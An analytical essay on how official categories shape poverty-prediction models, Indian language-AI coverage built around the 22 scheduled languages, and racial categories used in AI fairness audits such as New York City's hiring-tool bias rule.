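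Prediction errors add to the problem. A regression's predictions are always less spread out than the true values, because they leave out the variation that the proxies miss. Suppose the proxies explain a respectable half of the variation in log consumption, both actual and predicted values follow a bell curve, and the poverty line counts the poorest fifth of households as poor. Out of 100 households, 20 are poor, but only about 12 have a predicted score below the line. About 8 of those are really poor, so the test misses 12 of the 20. If the office instead pays the 20 households with the lowest scores, it reaches about 11 of the poor and misses about 9.

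In *Targeting the Poorest*, Stephen Kidd and Emily Wylde (2011) used surveys from Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka to test this kind of prediction. They found that a proxy means test aimed at the poorest fifth would miss between 44 and 55 percent of them, even if officials carried it out perfectly.

Vivi Alatas and colleagues (2012) worked with the Indonesian government to compare two ways of choosing who received a small one-off cash payment in 640 villages. In some villages, officials used a proxy means test. In others, villagers met and ranked everyone from richest to poorest. Judged by whether a household consumed less than $2 a person a day, the proxy test misclassified 30 percent of households, and the meetings misclassified about 3 percentage points more. Capture by local elites did not explain the difference. The villagers seemed to define poverty differently, giving more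 weight to how much a household could earn, and they were happier with the lists that the meetings produced. The extra 3 points are errors only if poverty is defined by consumption rather than as the villagers defined it.

### Maps and phone records

Surveys are slow and expensive, and some countries go a decade or more without one. David Lobell told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that censuses are also too rare and that interviewers seldom return to the same households. He and his colleagues had trained a deep learning model to estimate poverty from satellite images, using night lights and features such as roads, roofs and farmland. They still needed survey data for the poverty figures that the model learned to predict.

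For most of the larger poverty maps that survey was the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme that the United States funded from 1984 and that national statistical offices carried out in about 90 countries. Its main subjects are births, deaths and health, and it doesn't measure consumption. It records what households own and how they live, and combines the answers into a *wealth index*:

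index = a₁ × (asset₁ − average₁) ÷ spread₁ + a₂ × (asset₂ − average₂) ÷ spread₂ + …

The weights a come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of answers along which households differ most. The method has no information about which answers indicate wealth. In many countries, households differ most in whether they have electricity, piped water and a cement floor, and people in towns tend to have all three because the pipes and wires reach them. So the index can rate a poor family in a city above a farmer with good land and a herd. The programme's staff knew this, and in 2008 Shea Rutstein developed a version with separate scores for urban and rural households.

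Christopher Yeh and colleagues (2020) trained a model on wealth scores from about 20,000 African villages. Its predictions explained 70 percent of the variation in village wealth in countries left out of the training data. Guanghua Chi and colleagues (2022) used wealth scores from surveys in 56 countries to map wealth across 135 countries, in squares 2.4 kilometres wide.

How useful the 70 percent is depends on which differences in wealth the map explains. If the gap between town and countryside makes up 60 percent of the variation in wealth between places, a map that only separates towns from countryside will explain that 60 percent. It will explain none of the differences among villages, so it can't help a rural aid programme choose among them. Emily Aiken, Esther Rolf and Joshua Blumenstock (2023) examined maps in ten countries and found that they did noticeably worse within urban or within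 rural areas than over a whole country, and that the errors carried through to decisions about who would get aid.

The labels are also less precise in rural areas. To protect privacy, the DHS moves each survey location at random by up to 2 kilometres in towns and up to 5 in rural areas (10 for a few), so a model trained on rural data may be learning from images of the wrong place. Data for checking urban-rural gaps in model performance is scarce. *Mitigating Urban-Rural Disparities in Contrastive Representation Learning with Satellite Imagery* (2022), which studies models of land cover, found only two suitable datasets that had, or could be linked to, urban and rural labels, one from China and one from Slovenia.

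"Urban" is an official category, and the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) use each country's own definition. Satellite-based maps also disagree about which areas are urban. *A High Resolution Urban and Rural Settlement Map of Africa* (2024) compares several of them in Liberia, where a map with 1-kilometre squares classes wide areas as rural settlement and a finer one follows the buildings more closely. Anyone testing whether a poverty map has equal error in urban and rural areas must first choose one of these definitions or maps.

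Togo used predictions of poverty to distribute aid during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its emergency programme, Novissi, paid people through their mobile phones and began in 2020 with informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. Officials chose them by the occupation recorded on the voter roll, so an official category decided who was paid before any machine learning was involved. For the rural expansion, the government and the charity GiveDirectly used satellite imagery and a model trained on DHS wealth scores to pick the 100 poorest cantons. Within these cantons, they paid phone subscribers whom another model estimated to be living on less than $1.25 a day, based on their calling and spending patterns.

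The phone model also needed labels, and there was no time for a consumption survey. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022), who built and evaluated the system, surveyed about 10,000 subscribers by phone and gave each a proxy means test score, with weights from a national survey of 2018 and 2019. The model was therefore trained to predict an estimate of poverty. Measured against these scores, it missed 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic methods Togo was considering. It would have missed 9 to 35 percent more than a full register of households, which Togo didn't have. The system couldn't reach anyone without a phone or a voter card.

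Togo's digital minister, Cina Lawson, told TimesLIVE in *African software developers using artificial intelligence to fight inequality* (2022) that running Novissi in neighbouring countries would train the algorithm to understand poverty in West Africa. Data from more countries would certainly help the algorithm account for differences in roofs and calling habits across borders, but it wouldn't change what counts as poor, which comes from the survey.

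The survey's future is now in doubt. In February 2025 the United States government ended the DHS programme's funding while dismantling its aid agency, USAID, and surveys stopped partway through in a number of countries. The Gates Foundation later gave temporary money to finish some of the interrupted work. UNICEF's household surveys collect comparable data on assets, and governments can pay for their own surveys. But a poverty map is only as current as its labels, however new the satellite photographs. A model that links tin roofs to wealth scores from 2019 will keep doing so until new surveys update those scores.

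### Jordan and the alternatives

*Automated Neglect* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) sharply criticises the use of poverty prediction in Jordan's Takaful programme. The National Aid Fund, a government agency, runs Takaful with some funding from the World Bank. Some rules exclude families outright, for example if they own a car less than five years old. An algorithm then ranks the other applicants using 57 indicators, including their water and electricity use. Human Rights Watch interviewed people who needed an old car to fetch water and firewood and thought it had counted against them. Poor families can also have high electricity bills because their appliances are old and their homes are badly insulated.

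One of its objections concerns the definition of a household. The formula ranks larger households as poorer but counts only Jordanian citizens. Jordanian women can't pass their citizenship on to their children, so a woman with a foreign husband and four children may look like a household of one. This is an error only if the aim is to count everyone who shares the income. The program is correctly applying its rule about who counts, so improving its accuracy would not catch the problem.

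Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to move towards universal social security, in which everyone in a broad group, such as all children or all old people, gets a payment. Defenders of targeting reply that the money is limited. Suppose the budget in the example of 100 households is $100. If every household gets an equal share, each gets $1 and the 20 poor households get $20 in total. If the money goes only to the 20 lowest scorers, each gets $5, so the 11 poor households among them get $55 in total and the other 9 poor households get nothing. Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken (2018) made this comparison with data from Indonesia and Peru, and concluded that targeted payments could do considerably more good than universal ones, even with targeting errors, although targeted payments treat similar families differently.

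That result doesn't hold everywhere. Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle (2018) evaluated proxy means tests on data from nine African countries. The tests excluded many people who weren't poor, but also many who were. Giving everyone the same amount, or using a simple scorecard based on who lives in the household, reduced poverty as much or nearly as much. Targeting has less to offer where many people are poor and the proxies only weakly predict who is. Some of the poorest countries, where donors most want to use targeting, meet both conditions.

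The economists judge each method by how many errors it makes against the survey's definition of poverty, while Human Rights Watch asks what happens to a family that the definition leaves out, and whether it can find out why and appeal. In an Indonesian village meeting, the people who decided were at least there in person. A household that ranks just above the cut-off in Jordan can't see the weights, and an official who agrees that the family is poor may have no way to change its score.

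## Official language lists and the languages AI is built for

A poverty map takes its definition of poverty from its labels, but official language lists usually have an effect earlier, by helping to decide which languages get any labels, test sentences or funding. In India, the same 22 languages appear in the constitution, the census tables and the goals of most publicly funded language AI.

### Grierson and the mother-tongue question

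The census classification goes back to George Grierson, a British official who directed the Linguistic Survey of India. The linguist Ayesha Kidwai describes his method in a lecture, *From Counting Languages to Counting on Language in India* (2024). In 1896 Grierson asked district officials to name the dialects people spoke at home, away from the cities. He then collected specimens of each, including a translation of the parable of the Prodigal Son, so he could compare the same text across languages. He trusted the specimens more than the reported names. The India Forum's *India's Linguistic Diversity* gives his final count as 179 languages and 544 dialects.

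Grierson complained that officials used "Hindi" for the speech of Lucknow, Rajputana and Bihar, and thought these clearly "should not all be grouped together under one name". He grouped the main languages of Bihar (Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili) separately as Bihari, which he placed closer to Bengali than to Hindi.

The Office of the Registrar General, India, which runs the census, says on its *Language Division* page that it bases its language classification on Grierson's, with changes where later research supports them. Yet the census lists Bhojpuri and Magahi under Hindi, which Grierson had objected to officials doing. An opinion piece in ThePrint partly blames Grierson, because his label "Bihari" made several languages sound like one and later censuses used it for dialects of Hindi. The census office merged these languages into Hindi, though Grierson's label may have made that easier.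 Kidwai notes that the 1901 census tables grouped languages by family, while recent ones group them by their status in the constitution.

Census enumerators ask for a person's mother tongue, meaning the language the person's mother spoke to them in childhood. They have to write down whatever name they hear and may not decide that it is a dialect of something else. If they suspect an organized campaign has influenced the answers, they still record them and tell a supervisor. The answers can therefore reflect loyalty as well as the language people speak. The number of people naming Sanskrit rose from 6,106 in 1981 to 49,736 in 1991, then fell to 14,135 in 2001.

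### From 19,569 answers to 121 languages

Office of the Registrar General, India's *Language* (2018) explains how staff reduced the answers from the 2011 census:

1. People gave 19,569 different names for their mother tongues.
2. Staff corrected and merged these into 1,369 "rationalized" mother tongues. They could not place another 1,474 names, which went into a residual category.
3. Of the 1,369, they published the names of the 270 that had at least 10,000 speakers nationwide. Smaller ones went under "Others" within a larger language.
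4. They grouped the 270 under 121 languages. The constitution lists 22 of these, which cover 123 of the mother tongues, and the other 99 cover 147.

*Building an Open Data Infrastructure for Indian Languages* (2022), from AI4Bharat, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, mistakenly applies the census's 10,000-speaker threshold to 1,369 mother tongues, when only 270 meet it. The threshold is a choice, since the 1961 census named 1,652 mother tongues, however few people spoke them.

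The merging matters most for Hindi. The census reports 528.3 million Hindi speakers, but only 322.2 million called their language Hindi. The remaining 206 million gave one of 55 other named mother tongues or one the census doesn't name. About 50.6 million said Bhojpuri, 25.8 million Rajasthani, 16.2 million Chhattisgarhi and 12.7 million Magahi.

The "Others" line under Hindi covers 16.7 million people, which seems inconsistent with the published rule that it includes only mother tongues with fewer than 10,000 speakers. Under that rule, the line would have to contain at least 1,672 mother tongues, but the census recognized only 1,369 in the whole country. Either the line includes some larger mother tongues without naming them, or staff counted answers under Hindi that were not among the 1,369 recognized mother tongues.

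None of this, including the census total, settles whether Bhojpuri is a separate language or a dialect, because linguists have no agreed test for telling the two apart.

### The Eighth Schedule

The list of 22 languages is in the Eighth Schedule of India's constitution, which named 14 languages in 1950. According to Kidwai, its drafters first thought of it as a list of languages that could enrich Hindi as Hindi became a language for the whole country. Jaipal Singh, a member of the assembly that wrote the constitution, asked to include three tribal languages (Mundari, Gondi and Oraon), and the majority refused. Parliament added Sindhi in 1967; Konkani, Manipuri and Nepali in 1992; and Bodo, Dogri, Maithili and Santali from 2004.

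Listing now brings central government support for a language's literature and makes the language eligible as a medium for secondary schooling and national competitive examinations. Speakers of 38 more languages, including Bhojpuri and Magahi, have asked for their languages to be listed. The government has no fixed criteria for deciding.

The number of speakers clearly doesn't determine which languages are listed. In the 2011 census, more people named Bhojpuri, which is not listed, than named 15 of the 22 listed languages, including Kannada and Malayalam. Sanskrit is listed, though the census recorded only 24,821 speakers. Neighbouring Maithili had about a quarter as many speakers as Bhojpuri. The census counted Maithili under Hindi, as it does Bhojpuri, until Maithili joined the schedule, and has counted it separately since.

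### How 22 languages became 22 targets

In July 2022 the Indian government launched Bhashini, a programme that provides translation, speech recognition and similar tools to public services. The official fact sheet, Press Information Bureau's *BHASHINI* (2022), gives its aim as "easy access to the internet and digital services in Indian languages". In March 2023 the minister described a three-year mission "for all 22 Scheduled Indian Languages" in a written answer to parliament, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Status of Bhashini* (2023), which gives no reason for choosing those languages.

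The projects that built the data and models did give reasons for covering the 22 languages. AI4Bharat, which ran Bhashini's data unit, wanted to cover "at least" these because many languages "may lie outside the commercial interest of current technology providers". In the paper on AI4Bharat's translation model *IndicTrans2*, Gala, Chitale and colleagues (2023) argue that the government is "under an obligation to take measures to develop these languages" and add that about 97 percent of Indians speak one of the 22 as a first language.

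The 97 percent figure comes from the census, so it includes the 206 million people who named a mother tongue other than Hindi but whom the census grouped under Hindi. Without them the figure is about 80 percent. Many of these people read Hindi at school and can use a Hindi tool, but they told the enumerator they grew up speaking something else.

Gala and colleagues then used the list to build training data, a model and a benchmark called IN22. Translators produced 644,000 sentence pairs across the 22 languages, including seven that previously had no hand-made data of this kind. One version of the model translates directly between any two of the languages, in 462 directions (22 × 21). The training data has 27,700 new hand-made sentence pairs for Sanskrit, more than the number of Indians who called it their mother tongue, and none for Bhojpuri.

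Sarvam AI, an Indian startup, has moved towards the same list. Its 2024 model covered ten Indian languages. It then built a translation model on Google's Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* reports that this model handles single paragraphs in all 22 languages and longer documents in 15. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes two later language models, which the company trained with computing power from the government's IndiaAI mission. The company reports the larger model's performance "across 22 Indian languages" and says only that "the Indian context and languages" were a major focus, apparently seeing no need to explain the number 22. Its speech recognition also covers all 22, according to the Press Information Bureau, and its synthetic voices cover 11.

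BharatGen, a government-funded model led by IIT Bombay, also targets the 22 scheduled languages. In February 2026 Parimal Suklabaidya, a member of parliament from Assam, asked what such projects were doing for the state's languages, including Bishnupriya Manipuri, which has about 80,000 speakers and is not on the schedule. The reply, the Ministry of Education's *AI Language Assamese and Other Languages* (2026), describes BharatGen as supporting "all 22 Scheduled languages" and lists work on Assamese and Bengali, but doesn't mention Bishnupriya Manipuri.

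### What an average over 22 leaves out

Suppose model A scores 80 out of 100 on each of the 22 languages but 40 on Bhojpuri. Its average on the official list is 80, and would still be 80 if it scored zero on Bhojpuri. Model B is slightly worse on the 22 and much better on Bhojpuri:

| | Each of the 22 | Bhojpuri | Average of 22 | Average of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 80.0 | 78.3 |
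| Model B | 79 | 70 | 79.0 | 78.6 |

A ministry that tests only the languages on the official list will buy model A, but if it adds Bhojpuri to the test, it will buy model B. Weighting each language by its number of speakers barely changes the figures, provided that Bhojpuri speakers are weighted separately. If the ministry uses the census total for Hindi, which includes Bhojpuri speakers, they add to the weight of the standard Hindi test, and model A scores higher again.

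A looks acceptable even on the 23-language average. But the Hindi total includes 206 million people who gave another name for their language. If A scored 40 for all of them, its true average for "Hindi speakers" would be about 64.

*Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same totals, giving Hindi 528,347,193 speakers. The paper advised MLCommons, an industry consortium, on which Indian languages to include in its AI safety tests. It recommends Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu and Tamil because models are good at them and many people speak them. Hindi would top that list even with 322 million speakers, so the merger didn't change its place. But it removed Bhojpuri from the comparison, where it would have ranked just below Urdu.

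### Bhojpuri and its neighbours against Hindi

Most tests don't include Bhojpuri, so they can't show how much worse models are at it. Vaidya and colleagues found that only one of the evaluation studies they reviewed went beyond the 12 most widely spoken official languages. *INDIC DIALECT* (2026), a benchmark built to help fill the gap, finds that earlier resources for standard Hindi and related languages offer "no direct support for evaluating how models handle dialects".

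The one exception was IndicGenBench, by Harman Singh and colleagues (2024), which tests summarization, translation and question answering, with some tests covering 29 languages. It groups these languages by how much text is available online, with Hindi in the top group, Bhojpuri in the middle and Maithili in the lowest. Models generally did worse from each group to the next. Maithili is on the Eighth Schedule of India's constitution and Bhojpuri isn't, so on this evidence the amount of text matters more to performance than official status.

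In *MaiBERT*, Yadav, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Maithili alone and used it to sort news articles by topic. It was right 87.02 percent of the time, only 0.13 percent better overall than existing models for Nepali and Hindi, though some topics improved by 5 to 7 percent. So a model for a related language can do nearly as well on an easy task. Names and shared vocabulary are often enough for a program to recognize a sports story, but not to write good Maithili.

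Software can tell Hindi, Bhojpuri, Magahi, Awadhi and Braj apart. In a 2018 competition reported by Marcos Zampieri and colleagues, the winning program scored 0.96 out of a possible 1 at identifying which of the five languages a sentence was in. Developers can therefore measure Bhojpuri separately without waiting for the census to split it from Hindi.

Being on the list has not been enough to produce good models. Vaidya and colleagues rate performance on Odia and Punjabi, each with more than 33 million speakers, as low compared with the other big Indian languages. They also cite a study of twenty languages in which scores dropped sharply for Sindhi and Santali, both on the list. Yadav and colleagues say that Maithili still lacks adequate computing resources two decades after its recognition.

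### The case for the official list

The strongest argument for using the list of 22 scheduled languages is that companies would choose fewer on their own. Most models Vaidya and colleagues examined covered Hindi and at most nine or so others. No company had much reason to pay for translations into Dogri, with 2.6 million speakers, or Bodo, with 1.5 million, but a public programme bound to the schedule had to pay for them.

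Cost also limits how many languages can be covered. Making the same amount of hand-translated data for all 270 named mother tongues would cost about 12 times as much as for the 22 listed languages. AI4Bharat counts 27 unlisted languages with more than a million speakers, most of them grouped under Hindi. Adding only those would a little more than double the work, or less if models learn quickly from closely related languages.

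Listed languages are also easier to work with because schools teach many of them, examiners mark papers in them, and publishers have dictionaries and editors for them. Even so, three of the 22 (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Sindhi) needed two scripts each in the IndicTrans2 data. Bhojpuri is usually written in the same script as Hindi, but its spelling is less settled, so two good translators may disagree about a word, which makes its data more expensive to check.

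The Eighth Schedule of India's constitution is a weak legal basis for choosing which languages AI tools should support, because it only lists languages. The promise to develop them comes mainly from a 1968 parliamentary resolution. Two other articles of the constitution also cover languages outside the schedule. Under Article 350, anyone may submit a grievance in any language used in the country, and under Article 350A, states should offer primary schooling in the mother tongue to children of linguistic minorities. A government guided by those articles would build tools for Bhojpuri, which is not on the schedule, before building them for Sanskrit.

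### Languages outside the 22

Some languages outside India's Eighth Schedule have still received government support. Bhashini offers voice services in 22 languages and text services in 36, according to Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026). Adi Vaani, a separate government platform for tribal languages, began with Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi, of which only Santali is on the schedule. Another government scheme documents endangered languages with fewer than 10,000 speakers.

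Bhojpuri qualifies for neither of these schemes, since it is neither tribal nor small. Companies have been more interested in it, for commercial reasons. Microsoft expected the update that added Bhojpuri to its translator to affect nearly 61 million people, about 51 million of them Bhojpuri speakers. Google added Bhojpuri to its own translator in 2022, along with Maithili, Dogri and others. A language with tens of millions of speakers can get basic translation tools from companies without being listed in the schedule, but a smaller language like Bishnupriya Manipuri probably can't.

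Unlisted languages are at a greater disadvantage when new data has to be collected. In IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026), Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, says that state governments increasingly run their own data campaigns with the programme. Goa's government, for example, is collecting data in Konkani, the state's official language, which has 2.3 million speakers. Bhojpuri has more than twenty times as many speakers, but they are spread across states that do their official business in Hindi.

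Volunteers haven't closed the gap either. Bhojpuri has 0.014 percent of all Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.022 percent for Maithili and 0.256 percent for Hindi. Official recognition may partly explain the difference between Bhojpuri and Maithili, though people in Nepal write in both, and a few enthusiasts can change the size of a small Wikipedia. The table in Vaidya and colleagues' report also keeps Grierson's label, listing the Bhojpuri edition as "Bihari (Bhojpuri)".

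### Lists that speakers drew up

Masakhane, a network of African researchers and volunteers that began in 2019, included languages because their speakers came to work on them, not because they appeared on a government list. Members shared code and built translation systems for the African languages they wanted to support, and Wilhelmina Nekoto and colleagues (2020) reported benchmarks for more than 30 languages. A later Masakhane dataset for finding names in text covers ten languages, including Nigerian Pidgin. Tens of millions of people speak Nigerian Pidgin, but it has no official status in Nigeria, a position much like Bhojpuri's.

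This method, too, leaves out people whose language has no speaker with an internet connection, some programming skill and spare time. Volunteers also trained many early Masakhane systems on JW300, a collection of texts translated by Jehovah's Witnesses, so they could most easily work on languages the church had already chosen for its missions.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, works mainly on te reo Māori, which has been an official language since 1987. It didn't need the state's permission to choose the language, but it relied on the trust of the iwi (tribes) it serves to get recordings. In 2018 it held a competition in which people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, enough to train a speech recognition system. It has kept control of the recordings because it believes they belong to the community. Few state programmes could collect speech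 on those terms, though doing the same for 22 languages would be hard for most broadcasters.

Project Vaani, run by the Indian Institute of Science with funding from Google, samples speakers in India by district instead of choosing languages. It asks people to describe pictures in whatever they speak at home, so it includes Bhojpuri and Magahi because people in the sampled districts speak them. Districts are official categories too, but sampling by district doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether Bhojpuri is Hindi.

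## Official race and caste categories in fairness tests

Unlike Project Vaani, an auditor who tests an AI system for fairness must choose categories before starting, because the test compares groups. In the United States, these categories often come from the federal government through anti-discrimination law. An employer that turns down Black applicants more often than white ones may have to defend itself in court. Larger private employers must also file a yearly report, the EEO-1, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), breaking down their staff by race and sex.

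### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021, applies that form's categories to hiring software. Employers and employment agencies may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the results are public. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, defines the categories as those employers must report on the EEO-1. These are two sexes and seven race and ethnicity categories: Hispanic or Latino and, for everyone else, White, Black, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. The auditor must also test the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity.

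For each category the auditor computes an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

In the rule's invented example, a tool that screens résumés selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The white rate is the highest of the seven, so it is the reference:

412 ÷ 797 = 51.7 percent

170 ÷ 390 = 43.6 percent

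43.6 ÷ 51.7 = 0.84

If a tool gives scores instead of picking people, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median. The rule sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. That ratio would be hard to defend under the federal four-fifths rule, though.

Every ratio uses the highest selection rate as its denominator, so splitting one category can change the result for all the others. The EEO-1 counts people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as White, though a 2024 revision of the federal race standards gives them their own category. Suppose 97 of the 797 white applicants are Middle Eastern or North African and the tool selected 27 of them. The selection rate for the remaining white applicants is 385 ÷ 700, or 55 percent. The split reveals a group with a ratio of 0.51, as splitting A revealed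 A2. It also lowers the ratio for Black applicants from 0.84 to 0.79, just under four-fifths, although the tool made the same decision about every person.

Another problem is that the rule uses a percentage to decide which categories are too small to measure. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2 percent of the data, as long as the auditor explains why and still publishes the category's size and selection rate. Native Americans in the example are 41 people, or 1.6 percent. There is a decent statistical reason for the exemption, since one person can change a small group's ratio a lot. The tool picked 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79, and picking one more would have raised it to 0.90. But whether a group reaches 2 percent depends on the total number of applicants. The rule's other example has only 168, so four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander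 men are more than 2 percent and the auditor has to report a ratio for them. That ratio is 1.00, because three of the four scored above the median.

The rule's own example contains a mistake. The table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom 204 were selected, but the Hispanic rows in the table by race and sex add up to 395 applicants and 172 selected. The first pair gives an impact ratio of 0.97 and the second gives 0.84. Readers can find the error because the example includes the counts, which is a fair argument for making employers publish counts as well as ratios.

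It is less clear how far this binds developers. The law applies to employers, but in the rule's example the employer asks the software vendor for an audit, and the vendor supplies data from several customers. A vendor that wants to keep those customers has a reason to tune its tool to the EEO-1 categories, which then act as a fairness constraint. Employers can also avoid the law fairly easily. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so an employer that gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight presumably needs no audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing mishandled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

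### Categories that researchers chose for themselves

Most people who publish fairness research don't have to follow a rule like New York's, and for a while they used whatever categories were convenient. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined 60 papers that discussed race and were published at FAccT, the field's main conference, between 2018 and 2020. Of these, 24 used no racial categories, and 12 used abstract groups that others could specify later. The other 24 named specific categories, using 14 different schemes. Eleven papers compared only Black people and white people.

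Only 13 of the 60 papers gave a reason for their choice, including 9 of the 24 that named specific races. Some kept the categories that came with their data, as one team did with records from the Los Angeles City Attorney's office. Others used an algorithm that could handle only two groups, merged small groups to get steadier statistics, or followed earlier papers. One team had no sensitive information about anyone, so it used the first yes-or-no column in the dataset instead. Only three of the 24 papers disclosed how they classified multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, another put them under "other", and the third left them out.

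None of the papers used the exact categories of the US census, which is evidence against a simple version of the third premise, that AI objectives inherit the state's categories. Legal ideas clearly mattered, since 27 of the papers described race in terms of legal protection. But the choice to compare two groups probably has at least as much to do with mathematical convenience as with any statistical office.

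The official influence may be indirect, though. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, examined the race column in the Florida sheriff's records that ProPublica used to test COMPAS. The column nearly matches the census, but it counts Hispanic as a race and has no category for Pacific Islanders. They suggest that this may stem from a 1977 federal directive that set five groups for government statistics, including Hispanic. The federal government revised that scheme in 1997. A researcher who accepts such a column without question may therefore inherit an official scheme that does not match the current census.

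Abdu and colleagues' count is now mostly of historical interest. It covers the first three years of one conference, and a single author did all the coding. Abdu and colleagues say the conference has since become more self-critical. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, still found that researchers rarely justify their categories, but that finding relies heavily on the same count.

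### One name, different groups

Researchers who use the same racial categories may still assign people to them differently. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) compares four collections of face photographs used to test whether face software works equally well for everyone. All four sort faces into Black, White, Asian and South Asian, a scheme that comes partly from the US census, and annotators chose the category by looking at the face. Khan and Fu trained a separate program on each collection to predict its labels, then ran each program on the other three. The program trained on the BFW collection matched 90 percent of that collection's own labels but an average of 72 percent of the others'. For the RFW collection, the figures were 93 and 81 percent. For the remaining two programs, agreement fell by four or five points.

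That drop might only mean that the collections contain different sorts of faces. To check, Khan and Fu split each collection into thirds and trained a program on each third. In three of the four collections, the programs trained on thirds agreed with one another more than the four programs trained on full collections did, even though each had seen far fewer faces. Khan and Fu conclude that the collections apply conflicting rules about race. Their conclusion is reasonable, but photographs in one collection also share sources and style, so programs trained on its thirds share more than rules about race.

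Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and allows more than two judges. The four programs agreed most about faces labelled Black (0.78) and least about faces labelled White (about 0.62). Khan and Fu then collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups. The programs agreed almost perfectly about Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but much less about Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and the Baloch (0.35), who live mainly in Pakistan and Iran. With only 27 to 49 photographs per group, the exact order means little, but the wide gaps support the suspicion that the categories work best for people who look like the stereotype. A company that equalized its errors across races on one of these collections might still fail on another, although both would report results for "White" and "Asian".

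The word "Black" changes meaning between countries too. Mickel notes that in Australia it can refer to Aboriginal people, and that South Africa has a separate Coloured category for many people of mixed ancestry who would count as Black in the United States. A developer who used the "Black" column of an Australian dataset to test an American product would get a plausible result for the wrong population. Mickel proposes a documentation sheet called CIRCSheets, on which the makers of a dataset or model record which racial categories they chose, why, and how they assigned people to them. Such a sheet would have explained how the sheriff's office decided each defendant's race in the COMPAS data, which even the ProPublica journalists didn't know. It wouldn't help a researcher who knows that a column is bad but has no alternative.

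### Whether to use racial categories at all

Benthall and Haynes have a more basic objection: racial categories are themselves a ranking. They trace the American ones to the first census of 1790, which counted free white people separately from slaves, and to a law of the same year that reserved naturalization for free white persons. In 1923 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant, on the ground that he was Caucasian but not white. Later civil rights laws protected people under the same categories that earlier laws had used to discriminate against them. Because of this history, they think even a fairness test reinforces the categories. For existing datasets, they advise recording who assigned each racial label, when and in what circumstances.

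Hanna and colleagues agree with much of the criticism but reject the proposal to use segregated groups found by an algorithm instead. They argue that people would soon treat the new groups as races. Groups based on where people live might also be of little use for studying courts or hiring, and race affects people's lives whether or not an auditor records it.

Some researchers want auditors to ask which aspect of race a test needs. The box someone ticks on a form can differ from how they describe themselves in their own words, from what a stranger assumes, and from what they believe strangers assume. Discrimination usually depends on what others assume. An applicant might tick "two or more races" while her name and photograph lead a recruiter to see a Black woman. New York's audit would count any unfair treatment of her under "two or more races", so it would not affect the ratio for Black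 women.

Recorded race can also change with the outcome under study. Hanna and colleagues cite research finding that Americans may report a different race after losing a job or going to prison. Such changes would distort any test of prison software that relies on self-reported race. Benthall and Haynes mention the same research but note that critics attribute the finding to measurement error.

The best reply to all of these objections is that discrimination follows these categories, however they came about, and that victims need them to prove it. For example, Facebook guessed its users' "ethnic affinity" from the pages they engaged with, and ProPublica showed that advertisers could use this to hide housing adverts from Black, Hispanic and Asian users. Facebook withdrew the option. Researchers then found that advertisers could still discriminate through the remaining options, deliberately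 or not, and proposed judging the system by whom the adverts reach. This requires knowing the race of the people who had and hadn't seen an advert.

Removing race from a model's inputs also leaves developers to decide which other inputs, such as postcode, stand in for it. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, argues that judges used to make this decision. Official categories at least let a court check the result without accepting the developer's opinion of which inputs matter.

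Some unfairness can be found without calculating anything by race. Hanna and colleagues cite a study of American police forces that used software to predict crime. In 9 of 13 places, the software had taken in data produced while the force was under investigation for corrupt, biased or illegal policing. But investigators who accuse a police force of racial bias usually rely on counts of stops or arrests by race, so this evidence still partly depends on racial categories.

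A state can also abuse the official categories it defines. In a plain-language summary of the 60-paper study, Abdu (2023) describes an attempt in Louisiana to weaken Black voters by reclassifying multiracial Black residents as non-Black. A fairness test that used the new categories would have covered a smaller Black population, which might have made its results look better. So the reply justifies having categories that courts recognize, but not letting the state alone decide who belongs to them.

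### France, where the state doesn't count by race

The French census doesn't ask about race or ethnicity. In 2007 the Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have let researchers collect such data for studies of diversity, integration and discrimination. Researchers may still record facts such as a person's name, birthplace or earlier nationality. An American-style audit therefore has no official list of racial categories to start from, and employers have no racial records to give an auditor.

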